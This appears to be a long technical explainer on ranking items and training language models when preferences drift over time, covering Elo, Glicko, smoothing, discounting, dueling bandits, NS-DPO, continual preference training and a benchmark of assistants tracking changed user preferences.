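If tastes change, a single set of scores can't be right for every date. A ranking method can instead let scores change over time, so that item A might have a score of 0.8 in January and 0.3 in June. The Bradley–Terry model then applies on each date, using that date's scores.

There are usually too few comparisons to score items separately at each date. Scoring 100 items once means estimating 99 score differences, but scoring them separately every week for a year means estimating over 5,000 from the same comparisons. In most weeks, the comparisons would not connect all the items, even indirectly. Any workable method therefore has to use comparisons from other dates and assume something about how fast scores change.

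Most of these methods come from sport, where the players change over time. With preferences, the judges may change instead. The model contains only the probability of a win, so the same mathematics applies in both cases, but a rising score doesn't show whether an item got better or judges came to like it more.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo developed his rating system in 1959. It is best known from chess, but Go, football, Scrabble and video games use it too, according to *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024). After each game, the system adjusts only the ratings of the two players.

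The adjustment is a small step uphill on the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Let p be A's chance of beating B according to their current scores. If A wins, the log-likelihood of the game is log p. Calculus shows that raising A's score increases log p at a rate of 1 − p, and raising B's score decreases it at the same rate. If A loses, the log-likelihood is log(1 − p), and raising A's score decreases it at a rate of p. Moving each score a short way in the direction that makes the result more likely gives one rule for both cases:

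new rating of A = old rating of A + K · (result − p)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw, and K sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Chess ratings are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by about 174, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,500, and K is 20. The lead gives A a 64 percent chance of winning. If A wins, A gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and B loses 7.2. A win for B is more surprising, so it moves 12.8 points from A to B. If they draw, A loses 2.8 points.

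(Elo himself used the normal curve to calculate p. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that his original rule isn't quite a gradient step for Thurstone's model, because the true gradient has an extra factor that depends on the gap in ratings. Nearly everyone now uses the Bradley–Terry version.)

A full maximum-likelihood fit would keep taking steps, using all the games, until the scores stopped changing. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains that Elo takes one step per game, starting from the last rating and using only that game's result. Old results therefore lose influence as new games are played. With K at 20, the gap between A and B is 40 points wider if A wins a game than if B wins it. Later games shrink this difference, because with a wider gap A gains less from each win and loses more from each defeat. If the two are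 evenly matched and play only each other, each game removes about 5.8 percent of the remaining difference, so the 40 points shrink to about 20 after 12 games and about 0.1 after 100.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves a similar result for any number of players with fixed strengths, using a version of Elo that caps the ratings. If two copies of the system start from different ratings and process the same games, the expected squared distance between them shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per game. The guaranteed percentage is smaller when the games connect the players poorly.

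The fading makes Elo ratings less accurate when nobody's strength changes, because each new game keeps moving them. With K at 20, the gap between two equal players typically strays about 60 points from zero, enough to turn a true 50 percent chance into a predicted 59 percent. That is roughly the accuracy of a fit to only 34 games. Lowering K to 5 halves the straying, but old results then fade four times as slowly. The US Chess Federation gives experienced players a smaller K than new ones. Since K is the step size of a fitting procedure, *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) points out that researchers can also choose it by cross-validation, which means testing how well each value predicts results left out of the fit.

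Even when strengths change, a player's Elo rating always equals the starting rating plus K times the difference between actual and expected wins so far. If K is 20 and the rating stays within 400 points of its start for 1,000 games, actual and expected wins can differ by at most 20, or 2% of the games. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) proves a general form of this result and confirms it on Chatbot Arena votes. The guarantee is fairly weak, since predictions could be too high against some opponents and too low against others and still be right on average.

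*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that when each player has few games, Elo tends to predict better than more complex methods, even though its assumptions fit the data less well.

One thing Elo ignores is how long ago a player last competed. The statistician Mark Glickman's Glicko system gives each rating an uncertainty, which shrinks with every game and grows while the player is away:

(uncertainty after t months)² = (uncertainty now)² + c² · t

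Suppose a player's uncertainty is 50 points and c is 35. After 12 months without games, the uncertainty grows to √(2,500 + 12 × 1,225), or 131 points. More uncertain ratings change more after each game, so a win against an opponent with the same rating and no uncertainty earns this player 7 points before the break and 43 after it. The same rule would suit an AI model that nobody has compared for a year. Its old score would still be the best guess, but with a wide margin of error, and a few new votes could change it a lot.

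### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using Elo

Chatbot Arena used Elo when it opened in May 2023 and replaced it with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in December. In a blog post about the change, Chiang and colleagues explained that ratings from the standard Elo procedure had varied a lot, and that they had tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but let good new models rise quickly. Before the switch, they had ended up shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and computing Elo ratings for each. This made the scores stable, but it also removed Elo's main advantage, its emphasis on recent votes, because in a random order an old vote is as likely to come last as a new one.

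According to the post, chess differs from Arena in two ways. Chess needs a method that works without a central record of every game, while Arena has all its votes in one place. Chess players also improve or decline, while most of the listed models don't change. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged, however, that companies can alter the models they host without telling anyone. The new method gave nearly the same ranking. Its main benefit was better error margins, which were now wider for new models with few votes.

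Because the ranking assumes that models stay the same, the team split GPT-4 into its March and June versions, which scored 1,201 and 1,152 points. The 49-point gap means the March version should beat the June version 57 percent of the time. The team wasn't sure the gap was real. The March version had been off the site since OpenAI's update in late June, so it had never been compared with the newer models, and different visitors might have judged it. The team brought it back, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which supported the earlier comparisons.

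The premise is only about the models, so the new method can't represent a change in the visitors or their questions, which the post lists as a possible explanation for the GPT-4 gap.

### Weighting comparisons by date

Another approach is smoothing, which computes scores for any chosen date from all the comparisons but gives more weight to those made near that date. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, first multiply each comparison by a weight such as

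weight = exp(−(time from the chosen date)² / (2h²))

and then fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins. If h is three months, a comparison made three months from the chosen date gets 61 percent of the full weight, one made six months away gets 14 percent, and one made nine months away gets 1 percent. Repeating the fit for a series of dates gives each item a curve. A smoothed score for last March can also use comparisons from April and May, which an Elo rating from March couldn't. For today's score, there are only earlier comparisons to use.

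Smoothing solves the problem of unconnected items. In a week of American football, 32 teams play only 16 of the 496 possible matchups. But the weights above never reach zero, so finite scores exist for every week as long as the games from all weeks together meet Ford's condition. A given week's scores may then depend heavily on games from much earlier or later.

A larger h reduces random error but includes comparisons from further away in time, which reflect different preferences. With T comparisons in total, the number near the chosen date is proportional to hT, so the random error shrinks like 1/√(hT). If preferences change at a limited rate, the more distant comparisons add an error proportional to h. The two errors balance when h is proportional to T^(−1/3), and the total error then shrinks at the same rate. With fixed scores, it would shrink like T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore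 takes eight times as many comparisons when scores change, rather than four. Bong and colleagues prove a version of this result, with extra logarithmic factors, for data in which all pairs are compared about equally often. In practice, they choose h by leaving out one comparison at a time and checking which value predicts it best.

One simulation covered 50 items over 50 periods, with one comparison per pair in each period. Fitting each period separately put items an average of 3.75 places from their true rank, and smoothing over time reduced this to 2.29. When the simulated results didn't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average error was 10.7 places without smoothing and 5.5 with it. But smoothing hardly improved predictions of individual wins and losses, probably because a single result is mostly luck.

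*Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (Karlé and Tyagi, 2023) also smooths Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, by giving equal weight to all comparisons within a window around the chosen date and ignoring the rest. It proves that the error shrinks like T^(−1/3), where T is now the number of dates with data, even if the comparisons from any single date leave some items unconnected.

In *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) use gradually declining weights instead. Their method runs much faster than a smoothed likelihood fit. A new comparison changes only two rows of the table of moves that the walker follows, so a formula can update the scores without recalculating them from scratch. They tested several methods on three seasons of NBA basketball, predicting each game from earlier games only.

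| Method | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rank Centrality, no smoothing | 59.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, no smoothing | 59.5% |
| Smoothed Rank Centrality, h = 0.1 seasons | 63.0% |
| Smoothed Rank Centrality, h = 1 season | 63.8% |
| Smoothed Rank Centrality, h = 1.5 seasons | 61.7% |
| Smoothed Bradley–Terry, h = 1 season | 63.6% |
| Elo, adjusted for margin of victory | 63.6% |

Letting scores change over time clearly helped here. The static methods, which gave full weight to games from up to nine seasons earlier, got about 150 more of the 3,690 games wrong. The choice among methods with changing scores mattered much less. Smoothed Rank Centrality beat Elo by about ten games, which could easily be chance, and h = 1 looks best only in hindsight. However, Elo had the advantage of using the margin of victory.

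Smoothing works badly when preferences change suddenly. If A's share of wins drops from 70 to 30 percent overnight, perhaps because a website has attracted a new group of judges, a smoothed estimate falls gradually and passes through values, such as 50 percent, that were never correct.

Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, sort items into groups with similar score curves and look for dates when the groups suddenly change. They choose the division of the timeline with the lowest total of the model's error in fitting the results, a penalty for every group and a penalty for every extra period. Without the penalties, the method would find a change at almost every date. Comparing curves instead of averages lets the method separate a rising player from a declining one with the same average. In one set of simulations, their method separated all the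 pairs that belonged in different groups, while a static grouping method separated only 64 percent.

In data from five NBA seasons, the method found two changes, one at the 2016 trade deadline and one at the end of the 2016–17 season. The researchers allowed changes only at trade deadlines or between seasons. Someone studying preferences could similarly allow changes only on the dates of website redesigns or new instructions to judges, but the method would then miss changes on any date they hadn't listed.

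### Scores that take random steps

State-space models include an explicit assumption about how scores move. Usually, each month's score equals the previous month's score plus a random step, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The best-fitting history of scores is the one that maximizes

log-likelihood of the comparisons − sum of (monthly changes)² / (2τ²)

If τ is close to zero, the penalty on changes is so large that the scores barely move, and the result is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If τ is very large, each month's scores depend almost entirely on that month's comparisons.

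In the earlier example, 800 old comparisons favor A 70 percent of the time and 200 new ones favor A 30 percent of the time. In log-odds, the old comparisons put A ahead by 0.85 and the new ones put B ahead by 0.85. If the old comparisons are three years old and the gap between the two scores takes a random step with variance τ² every month, the 36 steps add 36τ² to the variance of the old estimate, which reduces its weight.

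| τ | Weight of the old estimate | Estimated chance that A wins today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 62% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 32% |
| 0.28 | 1% | 30% |

The data can help choose τ. If τ were 0.02, a swing this large would be about eight standard deviations from zero, so that value is almost certainly wrong. A τ of 0.28 makes the swing most likely. One swing is far too little to estimate τ well, but a dataset with many items over many months provides many changes to estimate it from.

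State-space models can estimate the speed of change from the data, which is an advantage over choosing K or h by hand, although cross-validation can also set those values from the data. State-space models also give every score an error margin that widens when comparisons are scarce. Glicko is a fast approximation to such a model. Statisticians have applied state-space models to sports results since at least 1994. The full calculation can be slow, and bell-curve steps spread a sudden change over several months, as smoothing does.

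### The price of forgetting

The simplest way to favor recent comparisons is to use a discount factor. The method multiplies each comparison's weight by a number below one for every month of its age, then fits the Bradley–Terry model as usual. With a monthly factor of 0.9, a comparison loses half its weight in about six and a half months.

In the example, each three-year-old comparison gets a weight of 0.9³⁶, or 0.0225, so the 800 old comparisons count as 18, of which 12.6 favor A. Adding the 200 new comparisons gives A 72.6 wins out of 218, or 33 percent. Without the discount, A would win 62 percent. Judges now choose A about 30 percent of the time, so the discounted estimate is much more accurate.

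But suppose nothing had changed, and A's true share was 70 percent all along. Discounting then wastes most of the evidence. The usual measure of how much is left is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision. Without discounting it is 1,000, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it is 218² / 200.4, or about 237. The margin of error rises from 2.8 to 5.8 points.

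The best factor therefore depends on how much preferences have changed. The next table shows the typical error (the root mean square, in percentage points) when A's true share is now 30 percent.

| A's share three years ago | No discount | Factor 0.97 | Factor 0.9 | New comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 35% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 32.0 | 22.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

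Each row has a different best option. A factor of 0.9 looks like a sensible compromise because it is never far from the best, but that is partly because the example has 200 new comparisons. With only 20, discarding the old ones would do much more harm. Finding out which row applies also takes many new comparisons, and by then the old ones are less useful.

Discounting also limits how precise scores can become. If the same number of comparisons arrives every month, a factor of 0.9 gives an effective sample of at most 19 months' worth of comparisons, however many years the data cover. With a factor of 0.97, the limit is about 66 months.

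Discounting old votes also can't correct the score of a retired AI model. If all of the model's votes are equally old, discounting multiplies them by the same number, so the best-fitting score still has to match the same old results. If a former opponent has since become more popular, the retired model's score rises too.

### Choosing pairs while preferences change

The methods so far take the comparisons as given. An online service that learns from its users also has to decide which items to show them, and showing poor items makes the service worse. A search engine might mix results from two ranking formulas and count which formula's results get more clicks. It has to try different formulas to find the best one, but it should also use the best one as much as possible. Researchers call this the dueling bandits problem, after the classic problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines,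 or "one-armed bandits".

They measure performance by regret. If some item beats all the others, the regret from one comparison is

(P(best beats first item) + P(best beats second item) − 1) / 2

If the best item would beat one of the two items shown 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the regret is 0.15. Showing the best item against itself gives zero regret.

When preferences change, the best item can change too. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two items, where the first always wins in the first half of the rounds and the second always wins in the second half. Suppose an algorithm shows only the first item for 1,000 rounds. Its regret is zero compared with using either item throughout, since both items do equally well overall. Dynamic regret uses a stricter standard, comparing the algorithm with the best item at each moment. By that standard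 its regret is 250, because it loses half a point in each of the last 500 rounds.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, developed an algorithm in which two players each pick one of the two items to show. Each player keeps a weight for every item, raises it when the item wins and picks items with higher weights more often. After every round, each player also adds a small share of its total weight to every item. Otherwise, an item that had lost for a long time would have almost no weight and would take too long to recover when tastes changed.

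Their bounds depend on how preferences change. For K items and T rounds that divide into S stretches with constant preferences, the dynamic regret is at most about

√(S · K · T)

ignoring constants and logarithms. This is what you would expect from learning afresh in each stretch. A stretch of T/S rounds costs about √(K · T/S), and there are S of them.

For gradual change, let V be the total movement, found by taking the largest change in any pair's win probability from each round to the next and adding these up. The bound is then about

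V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The reasoning is similar to that for choosing h in smoothing. The learner divides the rounds into blocks of length D and starts afresh in each. Learning adds about √(KD) to the regret per block, or T · √(K/D) in total, and drift within the blocks adds about V · D in total. Shortening the blocks increases the first term and reduces the second, and choosing D to balance them gives the formula.

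With 10 items, a million rounds and 10 stretches, the first formula gives a total loss of 10,000, or 0.01 per round on average. With gradual change and V equal to 10, the second gives about 46,000. The formulas leave out constants, so real losses could be several times higher or lower. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In their simulations, though, an older algorithm with no guarantee for changing preferences did nearly as well, so the worst case may not be typical.

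A practical weakness of the algorithm is that setting its learning rate requires knowing S or V in advance. If S is unknown, the guarantee for abrupt change weakens to S · √(KT), which is about 32,000 in the example instead of 10,000.

Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, works without advance knowledge of how often preferences change. It drops items once they have clearly lost, but retests them at random times. If every item does badly, it restarts, because this indicates that preferences have changed. Its guarantee also counts only changes in which item is best. If judges keep changing their minds about which of two poor items is worse, S can be as large as the number of rounds under Saha and Gupta's definition, while ANACONDA's count stays at zero. However, ANACONDA's bound has a factor of K instead of √K, so it is relatively worse when there are many items.

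A change in the best item may not matter much if the previous best item is still nearly as good. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, therefore count only significant shifts, which happen when every item has done badly at some point since the previous significant shift. They ask whether an algorithm can keep regret near √(K · T · number of significant shifts) without knowing that number.

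If we assume only that some item beats every other in each round, the answer is no. In the counterexample, a fair coin toss before each round decides between two sets of preferences for three items. With heads, item 1 always beats item 3, and item 2 is almost level with both. With tails, item 3 always beats item 1. Item 2 is a safe choice throughout, so there are no significant shifts. But every comparison comes out 50–50 on average, so the results don't show which item is safe. Any algorithm has an average regret of at least an eighth of a point per round in some version of this problem, however long it runs.

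Tracking is possible if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and a triangle inequality in every round. The triangle inequality limits how far the best of three items can be ahead of the worst. If A beats B 55 percent of the time and B beats C 55 percent of the time, A can beat C at most 60 percent of the time. The counterexample breaks this rule, because items 1 and 3 are almost level with item 2 but not with each other. Suk and Agarwal also show that tracking can fail if either condition is missing.

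The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both, even when its scores change from round to round. So if the model is right on each date, an algorithm can follow the changes that matter without knowing how many there will be. But real groups of judges can violate strong transitivity, as the earlier examples of cycles showed.

These algorithms are designed to show users good items, while a leaderboard has to score all its models accurately, including the poor ones. But both have to keep testing items that lost in the past. Saha and Gupta's algorithm does this by always giving every item some chance of appearing, and ANACONDA does it by scheduling trials.

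## Training language models on comparisons of different ages

A language model learns from comparisons of answers that are nearly all different, and each comparison also changes how it answers other questions. It has no list of scores that its developers can recompute every month. Non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which Son and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a discount factor to the DPO loss to give older comparisons less weight.

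### A discount factor in the loss

For a comparison made at time t, NS-DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards of that date:

P(judge chooses A over B at time t) = σ(reward of A at t − reward of B at t)

People will use the finished model at time T, so the reward at T is the one that matters. But the newest comparisons date from T − 1 and most are older. The method fits the reward at T to all of them, as if judges had made every choice today, but multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that shrinks with age. The DPO derivation still works because it involves the reward on only one date. This gives

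loss = −γ^(T−t−1) · log σ( β · log(p(chosen) / q(chosen)) − β · log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

As before, p is the model in training, q is the starting model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 time steps, and a comparison 99 steps older than the newest weighs 0.6 percent as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

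Suppose the model gives an old result a 12 percent chance and a new result an 88 percent chance. Ordinary DPO makes larger adjustments for results to which the model gives a low probability, so it adjusts the model about seven times as much for the old comparison as for the new one, other things being equal. If the old comparison is 99 steps older and γ is 0.95, NS-DPO adjusts the model about 22 times as much for the new comparison as for the old one. The direction of each adjustment stays the same, so an outdated comparison still moves the model the wrong way, but by less.

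### What the theory guarantees

For their mathematical analysis, Son and colleagues use a simpler model in which every answer has d features, and d weights determine how likely the model is to give each answer. The best weights change over time. If θ₁ is the list of best weights at step 1, θ₂ the list at step 2, and so on, the variation budget B limits how far they move in total:

|θ₂ − θ₁| + |θ₃ − θ₂| + … + |θ_T − θ_(T−1)| ≤ B

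The budget limits how far the weights can move in total, but not how fast. In the researchers' simulation, eight weights move gradually from (1, 0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which uses about 3.1 of the budget, while jumping there in a single step would use 2.8.

The analysis splits the error in the estimated weights into learning error and tracking error. Learning error comes from the limited number of noisy comparisons, and would exist even if preferences never changed. Tracking error arises because old choices reflect old preferences. A lower γ reduces tracking error but leaves less data to learn from. The proof uses γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so the discount is steeper when preferences change more. In the simulation, this formula gives about 0.94.

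They then bound the regret, which is the average reward lost because the model's weights aren't the best ones for time T. With n comparisons, it is at most about

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. When preferences don't change, the usual limits shrink like n^(−1/2), so four times as many are enough.

The proof of this guarantee allows only a limited number of comparisons per time step, so n can grow only as time passes. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, their total movement B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises instead of falling. More data helps only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. The proof also assumes that B is known in advance, and it doesn't cover full neural networks.

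### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues built three datasets with 100 time steps each and used them to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. They measured how often the trained model put new pairs of answers in the right order for step 101.

One dataset uses survey answers from different countries. Its preferences match those of people in the United States for the first third of the period and those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third, shifting gradually in between. NS-DPO put over 60 percent of the test pairs in the right order, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. The researchers drew the choices at random from each country's response rates, so even a perfect model would get some pairs wrong.

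They also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn how preferences depend on the date. This hardly helped, perhaps because the model had to extrapolate to a test date that never appears in the training data.

In another dataset, a reward model makes the choices at first, and a different one takes over at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagree from 50 to 100 percent. If they disagree on every pair and the switch comes at step 81, four-fifths of the training comparisons are wrong by the time of the test. Ordinary DPO then mostly learns the old preferences. NS-DPO can still learn the new ones because they have most of the weight, as the table shows for γ = 0.95. (The last row is an extra example that the researchers didn't test.)

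| First step with new preferences | Share of comparisons with new preferences | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |
| 91 | 10% | 40% |

NS-DPO stayed above 50 percent accuracy in all these tests. Its lead over ordinary DPO reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the choices. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on at most 70 percent of pairs.

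The remaining dataset consists of requests that test whether a chatbot is harmless. The preferred answer is at first the more helpful one and later the safer one. When this change was gradual, NS-DPO scored over 10 points higher than ordinary DPO.

### Why real drift may be harder

All the drift in these tests was artificial. The researchers chose when preferences would change and made the changes large. For example, they kept only survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. Real changes may be much smaller. On Chatbot Arena, the stronger model's share of the wins hardly changed during 2024.

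In the dataset about helpfulness and safety, the researchers also used their knowledge of when the change happened. For sudden changes, they set

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − step of the change)

For a change at step 81, this gives a γ of 0.76 (assuming natural logarithms), and a comparison from step 81 then weighs about 0.5 percent as much as the newest one. The formula makes the discount just steep enough to remove nearly all the influence of the outdated comparisons. But it uses the date of the change, and a developer wouldn't know when preferences changed or whether they had. The other two datasets are fairer tests because γ was 0.95 regardless of when preferences changed. A developer could choose γ by cross-validation, but would have to hold the newest comparisons out of the training data.

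Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm when preferences are stable, since it matched ordinary DPO on a drift-free version of the reward-model dataset. But at γ = 0.95, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 steps give about as much precision as 3,900 equally weighted ones. The dataset was probably large enough that the lost precision didn't matter, and with only 500 test pairs, a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

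The starting model may have limited NS-DPO's performance. Before using any of the methods, the researchers trained the model to imitate the chosen answers from every date, without discounting older ones. The penalty for moving away from this model therefore also pulled NS-DPO toward outdated preferences. Discounting older answers in this first stage too might improve the results.

NS-DPO also applies a single discount factor to all subjects, even though preferences about emoji might change within a year while preferences about clear explanations stay the same for decades. A more convincing test would use real votes with dates, such as Chatbot Arena's. Researchers could train on the votes up to some date, with and without a discount, and check which model better predicts later votes.

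### Dropping old comparisons

The simplest alternative is to delete comparisons older than some limit. Son and colleagues tried this only in their small simulation, where each time step has 20 comparisons and preferences are stable for the last third of the period. With only the latest 33 steps, the model ended up about as accurate as with NS-DPO but took more training. Keeping only ten steps slowed training further, and keeping many more than 33 lowered accuracy because the data included conflicting choices.

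NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, and its accuracy stayed above 80 percent for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. But this was an easy problem, with only eight weights to estimate. At γ = 0.5, the data were equivalent to only about 60 equally weighted comparisons, which was evidently enough. A language model has far more to learn, so deleting data or discounting it steeply would probably reduce its accuracy more.

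### Training in sequence

Developers can also continue training the existing model on only the new comparisons. This takes less computation than starting again with all the data, but it can overwrite what the model learned before, which is useful where preferences have changed but harmful elsewhere. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model first on comparisons about one goal and then on comparisons about another. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs for which training increased the chosen answer's advantage over the rejected one, relative to the original model. A score of 50 percent means no overall change.

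| First goal | Second goal | Accuracy on the first goal after training on it | After training on the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness (a dataset with a stronger safety signal) | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |

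In the first four cases, the model lost part of what it had learned, and in the last it lost nothing. The order of training also mattered. Helpfulness declined about twice as much when it was trained first as harmlessness did when it was trained first. The DPO penalty may limit the loss, because in the second stage it penalizes distance from the model that has already learned the first goal.

Bhandari and colleagues measured the directions in which the two goals push the model's parameters and found them nearly perpendicular in every dataset, so direct opposition between the goals doesn't seem to be the main cause of forgetting. But almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions, and this check could miss a weak conflict that adds up over many training steps.

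Forgetting can be worse over a longer sequence of tasks. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six tasks in turn, including helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. An AI judge then scored its answers on all six.

| Method | Average score at the end | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Limiting changes to important parameters | 46.2 | −11.8 |
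| Replaying some old comparisons | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all tasks together | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign also replays old comparisons, but reduces the influence of those the model already gets right. It multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model gives to the judge's choice. The multiplier is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and 0.01 when P is 88 percent. After each task, the method halves the part of the change in the model's parameters that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks and keeps the rest. This second step alone almost eliminated the forgetting, while the modified loss alone removed about a third of it.

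These methods protect old preferences, which is the wrong goal if the preferences have changed. Replaying an outdated comparison teaches the model the outdated preference again, and halving the changes that overlap with earlier ones could slow down a necessary correction. Neither study tested this, because the later comparisons were about different goals and did not reverse earlier choices. For instance, in the harmlessness and helpfulness data at the top of the first table, Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with opposite answers in the two parts. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that training on preferences has to reweight conflicting memories instead of treating everything learned earlier as equally reusable. NS-DPO bases its reweighting only on the date of each comparison.

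### Adapting from a few recent choices

A reward model could also avoid retraining by taking a few recent comparisons as input with each new question. It would infer the judge's current preferences from these examples, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studied this with judges whose preferences follow linear utility functions.

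They show that a simple version of the idea can fail even with unlimited examples. Their model counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference between the two answers' features, and averages the results over the examples. It then converts the average into weights by a fixed multiplication. Suppose the answers in every comparison differ by one unit of a single feature. If a judge's weight on that feature is 1, the average is 0.46. If the weight is 4, the average is 0.96, because it can never exceed 1 however strong the preference is. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the right weight for the first judge, but gives 2.1 instead of 4 for the second. The model would predict that the second judge picks the answer with more of the feature 89 percent of the time, but the true figure is 98 percent. With several features, errors like this can also change which answer the model predicts the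 judge will choose.

They solve this by also using response times. They assume that a judge gathers evidence until it favors one answer clearly enough, which takes less time when the preference is strong. Under this model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the difference in scores, so the fixed multiplication works for every judge.

Given enough varied comparisons, maximum likelihood can recover a judge's weights from choices alone, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they call adaptation from choices alone impossible. Their proof covers a model that can only average and multiply, but they found a similar problem with GPT-2, a much more flexible network. In tests with simulated judges, GPT-2 working from choices alone predicted 92.5 percent of choices correctly for the types of judge it had trained on and 69.4 percent for a new type. With response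 times, the figures were 90.5 and 87.5 percent.

The improvement was smaller with real people. In data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, GPT-2 was given 16 choices from people it hadn't trained on and predicted their other choices. It was right 63.1 percent of the time without response times and 70.5 percent with them. The test used new people rather than the same people at a later date, but the model's task is the same in both cases. The method is promising for changes that show up clearly in a few recent choices, but many datasets don't include response times.

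### Assistants that miss a change

An AI assistant may talk to the same person for months, and that person's preferences can change without any new comparison recording the change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models detect such changes, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 fictional users. In one history, a restaurant owner first likes emotional support through stories, but after several life events prefers a step-by-step plan. She later asks for a confidence boost before a debate, and the model must choose among five replies, one of which tells a story.

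Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time. Ten models scored below 20 percent, the rate expected from random guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the history.

Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. When models made a mistake on a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the mistakes had been spread evenly. So the models mostly had trouble using the history at all. But with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, 48 percent of the mistakes were the outdated reply.

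Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the relevant ones wasn't the models' main problem. With only the relevant conversations, over half of each model's mistakes were outdated replies (76 of 146 for GPT-6 Astra and 47 of 84 for Gemini 4 Argon). Newer models still make this mistake, although Gemini 4 Argon does much better overall.

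Searching the history for relevant passages lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52 to 42 percent. The model read only the ten passages that best matched the question's keywords. A conversation about a new job or a fire doesn't mention how the user likes to receive emotional support, so a search for that preference usually misses the conversation. Having the two newer models take notes on the relevant conversations also lowered their accuracy, to 21.5 and 42 percent.

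The life event doesn't always clearly imply the new preference. Three people who knew the old preference read the user's side of the conversation about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference for 87 percent of 60 questions. For the rest, the model's answer may have been as reasonable as the official one.

Real events also change preferences less reliably. The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5 percent of 470 events, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise. The data include cancelled events, which researchers could use to check how much ratings move when the event doesn't happen. But even if all the movement was real, an assistant that assumed a large change after every event would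 usually be wrong.

### Records that the user can correct

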